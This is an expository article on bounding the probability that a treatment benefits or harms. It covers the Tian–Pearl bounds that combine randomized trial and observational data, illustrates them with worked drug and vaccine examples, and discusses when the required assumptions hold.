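# Bounding the probability that a treatment benefits or harms, and the use of interval midpoints as estimates

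## Benefit, harm and why no experiment observes them

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how treatments, policies and exposures affect people. Most of its results are averages, such as how many more patients in a hundred recover with a drug than without it. A patient may also want to know the probability that someone like her would live with the drug but die without it, called the probability of benefit, and the probability that she would die with the drug but live without it, called the probability of harm. Both depend on what would happen to the same person with and without the treatment, and only one of these outcomes ever happens. Even unlimited data therefore usually leave a range of possible values for each probability.

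In *Personalized decision making*, Mueller and Pearl (2023) illustrate the difficulty with a randomized trial in which 10% of patients die in the drug group and 10% die in the placebo group. The drug may have no effect on anyone, so that 90% of people survive whether or not they take it and 10% die either way. Or it may save 10% of people and kill a different 10%, so that 80% survive either way, 10% survive only with the drug and 10% survive only without it. In both cases 90% of each group survives, and the same would be true of a drug that saves 3% and kills a different 3%.

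An official who counts only total deaths has no reason to care whether the drug has no effect on anyone's survival or saves some people and kills others, but a patient might. Mueller and Pearl suppose that the drug also relieves pain for a while. Everyone would then find the drug safe and worth having if it didn't affect survival. If it saved some and killed others, it would deter people with mild pain, but someone in unbearable pain might accept the risk for a one-in-ten chance of being saved.

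*A Definition of Causal Effect*, a set of UC Davis course notes, shows the same cancellation in a table of individuals. Treatment harms six of them and helps six others, so the average effect is zero. The "sharp causal null", as the notes define it, is the stronger claim that treatment changes no one's outcome. Equal death rates in a trial are evidence for a zero average effect but only weak evidence for the sharp null, because a drug with no average effect can still change many people's outcomes.

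### Potential outcomes and response types

The standard model gives each person two potential outcomes in advance, Y₁ if treated and Y₀ if untreated. Each equals 1 if the person recovers and 0 if not. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, trace the model to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and the term "potential outcomes" to Donald Rubin. They complain that the most famous description of the model wrongly credits Rubin with both.

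In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named the central obstacle the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference": nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit. Holland stresses the word "observe". When you flick a light switch, you feel sure you know what the room would have been like had you left it alone, and you are probably right, but you are relying on two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the response does not depend on when you run the test. Causal transience means that an earlier test does not affect a later one.

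Some drug research can rely on assumptions of this kind. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, describe cross-over studies in which volunteers take two formulations of a medicine on separate days and researchers measure the concentration in the blood each time. This design does not work when the outcome is death or recovery from a serious illness. A patient who has died under treatment cannot then be given the placebo, and a patient who has recovered is no longer in the same condition as at the start.

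With two possible outcomes under each of two treatments, everyone belongs to one of four response types.

| Response type | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | recovers | does not recover |
| Harmed | does not recover | recovers |
| Recovers either way | recovers | recovers |
| Recovers neither way | does not recover | does not recover |

These groups have other names. Epidemiologists often study exposures that cause disease, where the outcome coded 1 is the bad one. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* lists the names that Greenland and Robins gave the groups in 1986: doomed, susceptible-causative, susceptible-preventive and immune. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call them principal strata.

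The probability of benefit is the share of people who are of the helped type, and the probability of harm is the share who are of the harmed type. Much of the literature calls the probability of benefit the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), as *Probabilities of causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) does. The name reflects that a person of the helped type recovers with treatment (sufficiency) and would not recover without it (necessity).

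The average effect is the recovery rate if everyone is treated minus the rate if no one is. If everyone is treated, the people who recover are the helped and those who recover either way. If no one is treated, they are the harmed and those who recover either way. Subtract, and the group that recovers either way drops out:

average effect = probability of benefit − probability of harm

Sarvet and Stensrud credit this identity to Greenland and Robins's 1986 paper. It explains the zero-average drug at once, since 0 − 0 and 0.10 − 0.10 are the same number. It also shows how much a trial leaves open. Take a drug with which 49% of patients recover if treated and 21% if untreated, an average effect of 28 percentage points. There are four unknown shares. They must add up to one, the helped and the either-way group must add up to 0.49, and the harmed and the either-way group must add up to 0.21. Three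 equations for four unknowns leave exactly one number free. Here are two populations that would give this trial result:

| Response type | Nobody harmed | One in ten harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0.10 |
| Recovers either way | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Recovers neither way | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Fixing any one of the four shares determines the other three. Dawid and Senn take the share of people for whom treatment makes a difference, good or bad, as the free parameter. This share is 0.28 in the left-hand population and 0.48 in the right-hand one.

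Probabilities of benefit and harm can be defined even if each person's outcome under each treatment is not settled beforehand. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of recovering with treatment and a 30% chance without it, and only chance decides whether she recovers. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) treats the two outcomes as independent once the model includes every cause, so her probability of benefit is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and her probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The difference is 0.30, her average effect, as the identity requires. The paper also proves that models with and without irreducible chance permit exactly the same combinations of treatment choice and potential outcomes across a population. The limits on benefit and harm are therefore the same in both, unless a researcher adds assumptions about the mechanism.

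### What trial data and observational data measure

A trial assigns treatment at random, so each group is, apart from chance, a fair sample of everyone. The treated group's recovery rate estimates the rate if everyone took the drug, and the control group's estimates the rate if no one did. The trial contributes only these two rates here, which are 0.49 and 0.21 in the example.

Observational data come from people who choose for themselves, or whose doctors choose for them. They supply the shares of people in each combination of treatment and outcome. Dawid and Senn pair the trial above with these invented figures:

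| | Recovered | Did not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Untreated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

About 29% of the people who took the drug recovered (0.2 out of 0.7), compared with about 33% of those who didn't take it (0.1 out of 0.3). Comparing these rates makes the drug look slightly harmful, although the trial shows that it raises recovery by 28 points. The people who took it must have differed from those who didn't in ways that matter for recovery, which is called confounding. Confounding is usually a reason to distrust observational data, but it is useful for bounding benefit and harm because a person's choice carries information about that person.

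A person's natural choice is the treatment they would take if left to choose, whether or not they get it. Dawid and Senn call this "intention to treat", an awkward label because trialists already use the phrase for a method of analysis. In observational data, people receive the treatment they naturally choose, so researchers can infer the choice from the treatment received. People in a randomized trial still have a natural choice, but randomization overrides it and researchers usually don't record it.

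Combining the two sources requires assuming consistency, meaning that a person's outcome under a treatment is the same whether the person chose the treatment or an experimenter assigned it. Mueller and Pearl describe this as the claim that response depends on biology and not on the setting. If 20 of 100 people chose the drug and recovered, those 20 would also have recovered had a trial assigned the drug to all 100. The trial result implies that 49 of the 100 would recover on the drug, so the other 29 must be among the 30 who would have declined it. Almost everyone who avoids this drug would therefore recover on it, which neither source shows alone.

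The same reasoning can settle the case of the zero-average drug. Mueller and Pearl imagine a survey in which every patient survives, with or without the drug. The trial shows that 10% of people would die untreated. Since they are alive in the survey, they must have taken the drug, and it saved them. Another 10% would die if treated, so they must have avoided it. The drug is therefore double-edged, saving exactly 10% of people and killing exactly 10% if everyone takes it. If instead everyone who took the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived, the drug saved no one, because the takers died and the avoiders did not need it. That rules out the double-edged drug. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that both surveys are extreme, but the examples show that observational data can add information that no trial provides.

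Consistency can fail if nurses watch trial patients more closely than a family doctor would, or if patients take their pills more reliably in a trial. Mueller and Pearl rule out these problems by assuming perfect compliance and no placebo effects. Dawid and Senn use a weaker version of consistency, which requires the probabilities of recovery to match across settings but not each individual's outcome.

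The trial and the observational data must also describe the same population, a separate requirement that probably fails more easily in practice. Dawid and Senn think it highly implausible in most medical settings. Their evidence is the TARGET study of osteoarthritis drugs, which randomized patients to lumiracoxib or naproxen at some centres and to lumiracoxib or ibuprofen at others. Although the protocols were nearly identical, the patients in the two halves differed in important ways at the start, and even those who took lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two halves. If two halves of one trial can differ like that, a trial and a market survey can surely differ more. The calculations from the table above hold only for people whom both sources describe.

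### Uncertainty that more data do not remove

A larger trial reduces sampling error, but it cannot determine the probability of benefit. If 490 of 1,000 treated patients recover and 210 of 1,000 untreated ones do, the estimated effect is 28 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. With 100,000 patients in each group, the margin falls to about 0.4. The two populations in the earlier table, one with nobody harmed and the other with one in ten harmed, have the same recovery rates with and without treatment, so a trial of any size could not distinguish them.

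Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, says a researcher faces an identification problem when unlimited observations, combined with the stated assumptions, still cannot determine the quantity of interest. Finite samples add further uncertainty. Tian and Pearl formally define a quantity as identifiable if any two models that imply the same data also imply the same value for it. The inert drug and the double-edged drug would produce the same trial results but differ in the probability of benefit, so trials do not identify that probability. When the data and assumptions leave a range of values possible, the quantity is partially identified.

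The ends of that range are called bounds, and bounds are sharp when they mark the narrowest interval that the data and assumptions allow. For the drug with the 49% and 21% recovery rates, Dawid and Senn combine the trial with the observational table and find a probability of benefit between 0.28 and 0.40, and so a probability of harm between 0 and 0.12. Sharpness means that for every probability of benefit from 0.28 to 0.40, some population would reproduce every figure in both sources, while no population with a probability outside that range could. Tian and Pearl prove that their bounds are sharp, so only more information or a stronger assumption can tighten them. A sharp interval can still be wide, and may even run from 0 to 1.

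People still want a single number, often for good reasons. A clinic with fifty doses and two hundred patients has to rank the patients, and overlapping intervals do not give a ranking. Trialists like to summarise a drug by the number of patients doctors must treat to prevent one more death, calculated as one divided by the average effect, or 3.6 for a 28-point effect. Mueller and Pearl object that "prevent" is a claim about benefit, so the divisor should be the probability of benefit. If that probability were 0.40, the number to treat would be 2.5. The two calculations agree only if the drug harms nobody.

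One way to get the number is to assume that the treatment harms no one. This assumption, called monotonicity, makes the probability of benefit equal to the average effect, but under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. Another way is to replace the question with one that can be answered from the data. Manski regards this as common among economists and describes it as sacrificing "relevance for certitude". Dawid and Senn mention a third, suggested by Ang Li and Judea Pearl, which is to take the midpoint of the interval, here 0.34, and treat it as the true value.

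## How trial and observational data together bound the probability of benefit

Deriving the interval from 0.28 to 0.40 takes only addition and subtraction. The trial alone gives a wider interval, and the observational data on what people chose narrow it.

### The interval from the trial alone

Put the four response types in a two-by-two table, with the outcome if treated in the rows and the outcome if untreated in the columns. For the drug with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, the trial fixes all the totals and leaves one free number inside. Call that number B, the probability of benefit. Subtraction fills in the rest:

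| | Recovers if untreated | Does not recover if untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers if treated | 0.49 − B | B | 0.49 |
| Does not recover if treated | B − 0.28 | 0.79 − B | 0.51 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1 |

No share of people can be negative, so each cell limits B. The harmed cell is B − 0.28, so B must be at least 0.28. The cell for people who recover either way is 0.49 − B, so B can be at most 0.49. The last cell only limits B to at most 0.79, which is already guaranteed. The trial therefore puts the probability of benefit between 0.28 and 0.49, and the probability of harm, which is always 0.28 lower, between 0 and 0.21. The interval is sharp because every B in that range gives valid shares in all the cells.

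Write p for the recovery rate if everyone takes the treatment and q for the rate if no one does. The same steps give

max(0, p − q) ≤ B ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

A treatment can't help more people than would recover with it, or more than would fail to recover without it. Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, traces these limits to the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which apply when we know the separate distributions of two quantities but not how the quantities are related.

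The width of the interval is the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, which is 0.21 here. So a trial alone determines the probability of benefit exactly only if everyone or no one recovers in one of its two groups, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs". The interval is widest when both rates are near one half. In *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, Li and Pearl describe a hypothetical vaccine trial in which 53% of vaccinated people and 48% of unvaccinated people avoid infection. These rates are consistent with the vaccine protecting anywhere from 5% to 52% of people.

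### Choosers and avoiders

In Dawid and Senn's observational data, 70% of people take the drug (choosers) and 30% don't (avoiders). Random assignment puts both kinds, unlabelled, in each group of the trial in the same 70 to 30 proportion. The observational data show how choosers do with the drug and how avoiders do without it. Subtracting the choosers' contribution from the treated group's result shows how avoiders would do with the drug, and subtracting the avoiders' contribution from the untreated group's result shows how choosers would do without it.

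According to the trial, 21 of every 100 people would recover if no one took the drug. In the observational data, 10 in 100 people went without the drug and recovered, so 10 of those 21 are avoiders. The other 11 must be choosers, so 11 of the 70 choosers, about 16%, would have recovered without the drug. By the earlier calculation, 29 of the 30 avoiders, about 97%, would recover if they took it.

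Dawid and Senn state the step as a theorem. Let a, b, c and d be the observational shares of people who were treated and recovered (0.2), treated and did not recover (0.5), untreated and recovered (0.1), and untreated and did not recover (0.2). Then

choosers' recovery rate if untreated = (q − c) / (a + b)

avoiders' recovery rate if treated = (p − a) / (c + d)

The proof starts from the trial's recovery rate without treatment, which is the average of the choosers' and avoiders' rates, weighted by group size. The observational data give both group sizes and the avoiders' rate, so the choosers' rate is the only unknown. The theorem holds for any kind of outcome but requires exactly two treatment options. With three, the equation would have two unknowns, because the observational data would give the rate for only one of the three groups.

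Each group now has a known recovery rate under both treatments, as if it had been through a trial of its own, and the two-by-two argument applies to each separately. All the figures here are shares of the whole population:

| | Choosers | Avoiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of group | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Recover if treated | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Recover if untreated | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
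| Average effect | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Probability of benefit | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Probability of harm | 0 to 0.11 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.12 |

Choosers can contribute at most 0.20 to the probability of benefit, because only 20 of them recover with the drug. Avoiders can also contribute at most 0.20, because only 20 of them fail to recover without it. The free number in one group doesn't constrain the free number in the other, so both groups can be at their upper ends at once, or both at their lower ends. Adding the lower ends gives 0.28, and adding the upper ends gives 0.40, which is 0.09 below the trial's upper end of 0.49.

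### The formulas of Tian and Pearl

The same sums in letters give the general result. Among choosers, a recover if treated and q − c if untreated. Among avoiders, p − a recover if treated and c if untreated. Write r for a + c, the recovery rate when people choose for themselves. The two groups then have these limits:

choosers: max(0, r − q) to min(a, a + b + c − q)

avoiders: max(0, p − r) to min(p − a, d)

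Adding a choice of two terms to another choice of two terms gives four combinations at each end:

max(0, p − q, r − q, p − r) ≤ B ≤ min(p, 1 − q, a + d, p − q + b + c)

Moving from no treatment to free choice changes outcomes only for people who choose treatment. It raises recovery by r − q, so at least that fraction of people must benefit. Moving from free choice to treating everyone changes outcomes only for people who would otherwise avoid treatment. It raises recovery by p − r, so at least that fraction must benefit. For the upper limits, a person whom treatment helps recovers if they take it and does not if they avoid it. Every helped person is therefore in a or d, and benefit is at most a + d. A person whom treatment harms recovers only if they avoid it, so every harmed person is in b or c, and harm is at most b + c. Benefit equals harm plus the average effect, p − q, so it is at most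 b + c + p − q. Subtracting p − q from every term in the formula gives the bounds on harm.

Tian and Pearl reached these bounds in 2000 by another route. They crossed the four response types with the two natural choices, which makes eight kinds of people, and asked which sets of eight shares would reproduce both the trial and the observational data. Finding the smallest and largest possible helped share is then a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are all sums. For Dawid and Senn's drug it has these two extreme solutions:

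| Response type | Choosers, least benefit | Avoiders, least benefit | Choosers, most benefit | Avoiders, most benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Recovers either way | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Recovers neither way | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0 |

Both populations give 0.49 and 0.21 in a trial and 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 under free choice. Tian and Pearl used Alexander Balke's computer program to solve the problem symbolically and published the formulas without a proof. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) credits Li and Pearl with a 2019 proof. Dawid and Senn's split by natural choice leads to the same bounds, though they disapprove of how others use that split.

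### Men and women with the same trial result

Mueller and Pearl built an example to show how much observational data can matter. In a trial of a drug for a deadly disease, 49% of women survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the results for men are the same. After approval, a survey finds that 70% of each sex take the drug. Side effects and rumours of unexpected deaths may have put off the rest. Among women, 27% of those who take the drug survive, against 70% of those who avoid it. Among men, 70% survive in both groups, so in the survey the drug seems to have no effect on them.

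The trial implies that 21 of every 100 men would survive if none took the drug. In the survey, 21 of every 100 men avoided the drug and survived, so no man who chose the drug would have survived without it. The drug therefore saved all 49 men who chose it and survived. The trial also implies that 49 would survive if every man took the drug. Those must be the 49 who chose it and survived, so no man who avoided the drug would have survived on it. The drug would therefore have killed the 21 who avoided it and survived.

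For 100 women, the same calculation again shows that no choosers would survive without the drug, so it saved the 19 choosers who lived. If every woman took it, 49 would survive, made up of those 19 choosers and all 30 avoiders. Of the avoiders, 21 would have lived without the drug, and it would save the other 9.

| | Women who choose the drug | Women who avoid it | Men who choose the drug | Men who avoid it |
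|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of group | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Survive if treated | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Survive if untreated | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Helped | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

So the probability of benefit is 0.28 for women and 0.49 for men, and the probability of harm is 0 for women and 0.21 for men, although no trial of any size would have shown a difference between them. The formula's terms show where each answer comes from, with Dawid and Senn's drug alongside:

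| Term | Dawid and Senn's drug | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower: p − q | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Lower: r − q | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Lower: p − r | 0.19 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Upper: p | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Upper: 1 − q | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Upper: a + d | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Upper: p − q + b + c | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

For women, the intervals from the trial alone (0.28 to 0.49) and the survey alone (0 to 0.28) overlap only at 0.28, so comparing them would have been enough. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that the lower end of the survey-only interval, 0 to a + d, is never informative. The upper end is useful only when few people take the drug and survive or avoid it and die. Among the women, those groups are 19 and 9 in 100. For men, the survey alone gives 0 to 0.58, which contains the trial's whole interval and so doesn't narrow it. The difference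 r − q settles the men's case, and calculating it requires a number from each source.

Mueller and Pearl suggest that researchers could look for a marker of the men whom the drug would kill. Withholding the drug from those men would raise men's survival to 70%, and the drug would save 62% of the men still allowed to take it. In this example the men's own choice already serves as this marker, since men in the survey, who chose for themselves, survived at the same 70% rate. A doctor who knows a man's preference therefore knows how to treat him, but it is harder to decide for a man who has not been asked.

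### When the interval closes, and when the survey adds nothing

Mueller and Pearl designed the example to give exact answers. A footnote explains that they set the women's trial figure at 489 in 1,000 and the men's at 490 "to allow for clean point estimates". Exact answers require special data, as the width rule shows. The trial's interval was as wide as the smallest of four shares: those who recover and those who don't, with and without treatment. The combined interval's width is the sum of two such widths, one for choosers and one for avoiders. For Dawid and Senn's drug, that is 0.11 plus 0.01, or 0.12. The sum is zero only if, in each group, everyone would have the same outcome under at least one of the two options, treatment or no treatment. People usually have mixed outcomes under the option they chose, so in practice it has to be the option they turned down. In the example, no one who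 wanted the drug would survive without it, every woman who refused it would survive on it, and no man who refused it would survive on it.

An interval narrows gradually before it closes to a single point, though. If 23% of men had survived untreated in the trial instead of 21%, the interval for men would run from 0.47 to 0.49, which for most purposes is as good as a single number.

Tian and Pearl prove that the survey can narrow the trial's bounds only if there is confounding. Without it, choosers and avoiders would have the same recovery rates as each other under each treatment. Each group's interval would then be a scaled-down copy of the trial's, and adding the two copies would give the trial's interval back. Mueller and Pearl argue that the survey helps because people's "whims" about treatment reflect hidden facts about their health that also affect how they respond to it.

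Confounding alone isn't enough to narrow the bounds, however. Dawid and Senn show that the lower bound rises only when the treatment raises recovery on average in one group and lowers it in the other, as it does for the men. The upper bound falls only when different limits apply in the two groups. With their own drug, the share of choosers who benefit can't exceed the share who recover with treatment, and the share of avoiders who benefit can't exceed the share who fail to recover without it. Suppose instead that half of people chose that drug, with 0.2 of everyone choosing it and recovering, 0.3 choosing it and not recovering, 0.1 avoiding it and recovering, and 0.4 avoiding it and not recovering. Confounding is substantial, since 40% of choosers recover on the drug and 58% of avoiders would. But choosers who benefit make up between 0.09 and 0.20 of everyone, and avoiders who benefit make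 up between 0.19 and 0.29, so the total lies between 0.28 and 0.49, the same bounds the trial gave.

A survey can be useful even when it leaves the interval wide. Deja describes a vaccine example from Mueller and colleagues in which the trial puts the probability of benefit between 20% and 57% for older patients and between 10% and 55% for younger ones. These intervals overlap, so the trial alone doesn't show which group should be vaccinated first. Adding observational data could lower the older group's upper bound to 40% and raise the younger group's lower bound to 40%, in which case the younger patients would go first.

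Li and Pearl calculate in advance how much, on average, adding a survey to a trial would narrow the bounds. They treat r, the recovery rate under free choice, as equally likely to fall anywhere the trial allows. The expected rise in the lower bound is then the smallest of p², (1 − p)², q² and (1 − q)², divided by the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. A similar assumption about a + d gives the expected fall in the upper bound, with the same numerator over the smaller of p + 1 − q and 1 − p + q. Both gains are greatest when both recovery rates are near one half. For their vaccine trial, the formulas give a rise of 0.22 and a fall of 0.23. In their invented example of a car dealer whose customers buy 10% of the time with a discount and 90% without one, the expected rise is 0.01, and they advise against the survey. The trial alone already puts the probability of benefit between 0 and 0.10.

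For Dawid and Senn's drug, the formulas predict that the lower end of the interval will rise by 0.06 and the upper end will fall by 0.06. The actual changes are 0 and 0.09. These predictions are fairly close for averages, but the two formulas are hard to reconcile. When both recovery rates are 50%, the trial's interval is 0 to 0.50, and the formulas predict that the lower end will rise by 0.25 and the upper end will fall by 0.25. The average width would then be zero, so every survey would have to narrow the interval to a single point. Li and Pearl concede that nobody knows how such data are distributed.

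Li and Pearl's vaccine example also shows why it helps to calculate harm as well as benefit. In the invented survey, only 20% of people escape infection overall, and adding the survey data narrows the interval for benefit from 0.05–0.52 to 0.33–0.41. Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective because it protects at least a third of people. But the average effect is only 0.05, so the probability of harm must lie between 0.28 and 0.36, which means at least 28% of people would catch the virus if vaccinated and escape it if not.

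### What has to hold before anyone may subtract

Every step so far subtracts a survey number from a trial number. That makes sense only if consistency holds and both sources describe the same population, including the same split into choosers and avoiders.

Sometimes the numbers themselves show that one of these assumptions has failed. Everyone who took the drug and recovered in the survey would also recover if everyone took it, so p can't be below a, and similar reasoning covers the other shares:

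a ≤ p ≤ 1 − b and c ≤ q ≤ 1 − d

For Dawid and Senn's drug, p must lie between 0.20 and 0.50 and q between 0.10 and 0.80. The trial's values, 0.49 and 0.21, fall within these ranges. If 55% of patients had recovered on the drug in the trial, 35 avoiders per 100 patients would have had to recover on it, but there are only 30. Dawid and Senn would take that as evidence against the assumptions unless sampling error could explain it. *Inequality Constraints in Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2012) develops the same idea for larger causal models, which trial and observational data together can refute even when some variables are unobserved.

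The test is a weak safeguard. The permitted range for p is as wide as the share of avoiders, and the range for q is as wide as the share of choosers, so a trial of quite different patients could easily pass. The examples with exact answers only just pass. Given the men's survey, 0.49 and 0.21 are the lowest trial results possible. If 48% of treated men in the trial had survived instead of 49%, no population could have produced both sets of data. The women's figures are also at the edge of their ranges. Leaving aside outcomes that are certain under the treatment people choose, the data give an exact probability of benefit only when p and q are both at an end of their permitted range, where a slight change in either could refute the assumptions behind the calculation.

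The usual way to check an observational study is to see whether it agrees with a trial. *Randomized trials and their observational emulations* (2022) explains when the average outcome among people assigned a treatment should match the average among people who chose it, and advises against relying too heavily on formal tests. This check doesn't help with bounds, because observational data narrow them only when the two sources disagree. The narrowing is valid if the disagreement comes from confounding, but not if it comes from studying different people. We can't tell these cases apart from the figures unless one of the inequalities fails.

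Dawid and Senn think the likelier explanation is that the trial and observational data come from different people. They most strongly question the assumption that both groups share the same distribution of natural choice, which they call "vital but highly questionable". The TARGET trial of osteoarthritis drugs is good evidence for their view. It included about 18,244 patients at 849 centres, according to Senn (2022), *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment*. The trial randomised patients to drugs within each centre, but it did not randomise which of the two comparisons each centre ran. The analysts therefore compared patients only with others in the same half of the trial. Senn, Collignon and Schritz argue in *Historical controls* that patients from the other half are as good as any outside controls one could find, and in practice much better than most, but "still not good enough". The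 problem is differences between centres, so recruiting more patients at the same centres doesn't solve it, and a very large survey may be just as inaccurate as a small one.

*Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023), which uses trials to measure how badly confounded an observational study is, makes a milder assumption than that both studies sample the same population. It assumes that the kinds of people in the trial also appear in the observational study and that the causal mechanism is the same in both. Under this assumption, one could calculate bounds for each kind of person and then average them over the trial's mix of people. But people of the same kind would still have to make the same treatment choices in both settings, and trials seldom record which treatment participants would have chosen.

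### When only the average effect carries over

Mueller and Pearl accept part of this criticism. Trials recruit by strict health criteria, and taking part creates hopes and fears of its own, so clinicians distrust the separate recovery rates and report only the difference, in the hope that the distortions cancel. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*, work out what is left if the average effect carries over to the survey's population and the two rates do not. Without a survey, an effect of 0.28 says only that the probability of benefit is at least 0.28. With one, the bounds are

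max(0, average effect) ≤ B ≤ min(a + d, average effect + b + c)

Comparing the two sets of assumptions on the three examples gives very uneven results:

| | Both trial rates carry over | Only the average effect carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Senn's drug, benefit | 0.28 to 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Women, benefit | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Women, harm | 0 | 0 |
| Men, benefit | 0.49 | 0.28 to 0.58 |
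| Men, harm | 0.21 | 0 to 0.30 |

If only the difference in survival rates carries over from the trial to the people in the survey, the bounds for Dawid and Senn's drug do not change, because the lower bound is the average effect and the upper bound comes from the survey alone. The result for women also holds, since a + d shows that the drug could have helped at most 28 women in 100, and an average effect of 28 points then means it helped all 28 and harmed none. But the claim that the drug would kill a fifth of men requires the trial's absolute survival rates to hold for the men in the survey. If only the difference holds, the drug may harm no men.

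Expecting the difference to carry over is also an assumption about scale. In the volunteer studies of two formulations that Dawid and Senn describe, researchers expect the ratio between the formulations, but not the levels, to carry over to patients. If the ratio, rather than the difference, also carries over for a drug that raises recovery from 21% to 49%, then among sicker patients, of whom 12% recover untreated, the drug would raise recovery to 28%. That is an effect of 16 points rather than 28. Dawid and Senn accept that a trial's average effect may at least have the right sign elsewhere. If only the sign carries over, the probability of benefit from the drug in their example is above 0 and at most 0.40.

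The survey offers a loose check here too. It limits the average effect to the range from a + d − 1 to a + d, which is always one unit wide. For Dawid and Senn's drug, the range is −0.60 to 0.40.

### Trials with a free-choice arm

A better remedy is to collect both kinds of data from one group of people. In a two-stage randomised preference design, as Deja describes it, researchers first randomise participants either to have a treatment assigned or to choose for themselves. The assigned participants are then randomised to treatment or no treatment and supply p and q, while the free-choice participants supply a, b, c and d. Because the groups are formed at random, they represent the same population, with the same mix of choosers and avoiders. Researchers have used such designs in surveys, including one on the effects of partisan media in a national online sample of 7,298 people. The design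 identifies the average effect among choosers and among avoiders, but it still gives only an interval for the probability of benefit.

A partially randomised preference design sounds similar but doesn't supply the data these bounds need. It gives people with strong preferences the treatment they want and randomises only those with mild preferences. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) notes that such a study recruits people who would refuse an ordinary trial, but that its estimate of the average effect covers only those with mild preferences. The bounds require the randomised participants and those who choose their treatment to represent the same population, and this design makes the two groups differ.

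Asking every trial participant before randomisation which treatment they would pick costs less than running a separate survey. Dawid and Senn point out that when an experiment records natural choice, it can be used like any other covariate, meaning a characteristic measured before treatment. The trial then gives the choosers' and avoiders' recovery rates directly, so no matching survey is needed. However, the treatment participants name when asked may differ from the one they would pick if the choice were real.

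Even the two-stage design has to assume consistency. Deja's example of how this assumption could fail is the satisfaction of getting one's preferred treatment, which could easily affect outcomes such as pain or mood.

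## Narrowing the interval with covariates and causal assumptions

Separating choosers from avoiders narrows the interval when the two groups respond differently to treatment. Separating people by age, sex, disease severity or other covariates can also narrow it. An analyst calculates the interval within each group and then averages the intervals, weighting each group by its share of the population.

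The averaged interval is never wider than the interval for the whole population. Each limit in the formula, such as p − q, adds or subtracts shares, so its average over the groups equals its value for the whole population. The whole-population formula applies one limit to everyone, while the separate calculations use the tightest limit in each group, and the average of these is at least as tight as the average of any single limit.

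### When dividing patients into groups helps

Take the drug with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, and suppose that only the trial is available, so that the interval is 0.28 to 0.49. Here are three invented ways of dividing its patients into equal halves:

| Division | Group | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild disease | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
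| | Severe disease | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| | Average | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.28 to 0.34 |
| Genetic marker | Carriers | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| | Non-carriers | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 to 0.20 |
| | Average | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.38 to 0.49 |
| Age | Under 60 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 to 0.59 |
| | 60 and over | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| | Average | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.28 to 0.49 |

Dividing patients by severity lowers the upper end of the interval to 0.34. Among patients with mild disease, 40% would recover without the drug, so it can help at most 60% of them. Among patients with severe disease, it can help at most the 8% who recover with it. Dividing by the marker raises the lower end to 0.38. The drug raises recovery by 76 points among carriers and lowers it by 20 points among the rest, and these effects partly cancel in the overall effect of 28 points. Dividing by age does not narrow the interval,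 although younger patients recover far more often than older ones with or without the drug.

With only trial data, the lower end rises under the same condition as with choosers and avoiders, which is that the treatment raises recovery in some groups and lowers it in others. The upper end falls only if the two recovery rates add up to more than 100% in some groups and less than 100% in others. Survey data add more limits to the formula, so dividing patients into groups can narrow the interval in more ways. Finer divisions leave fewer patients in each group, which makes the limits harder to estimate.

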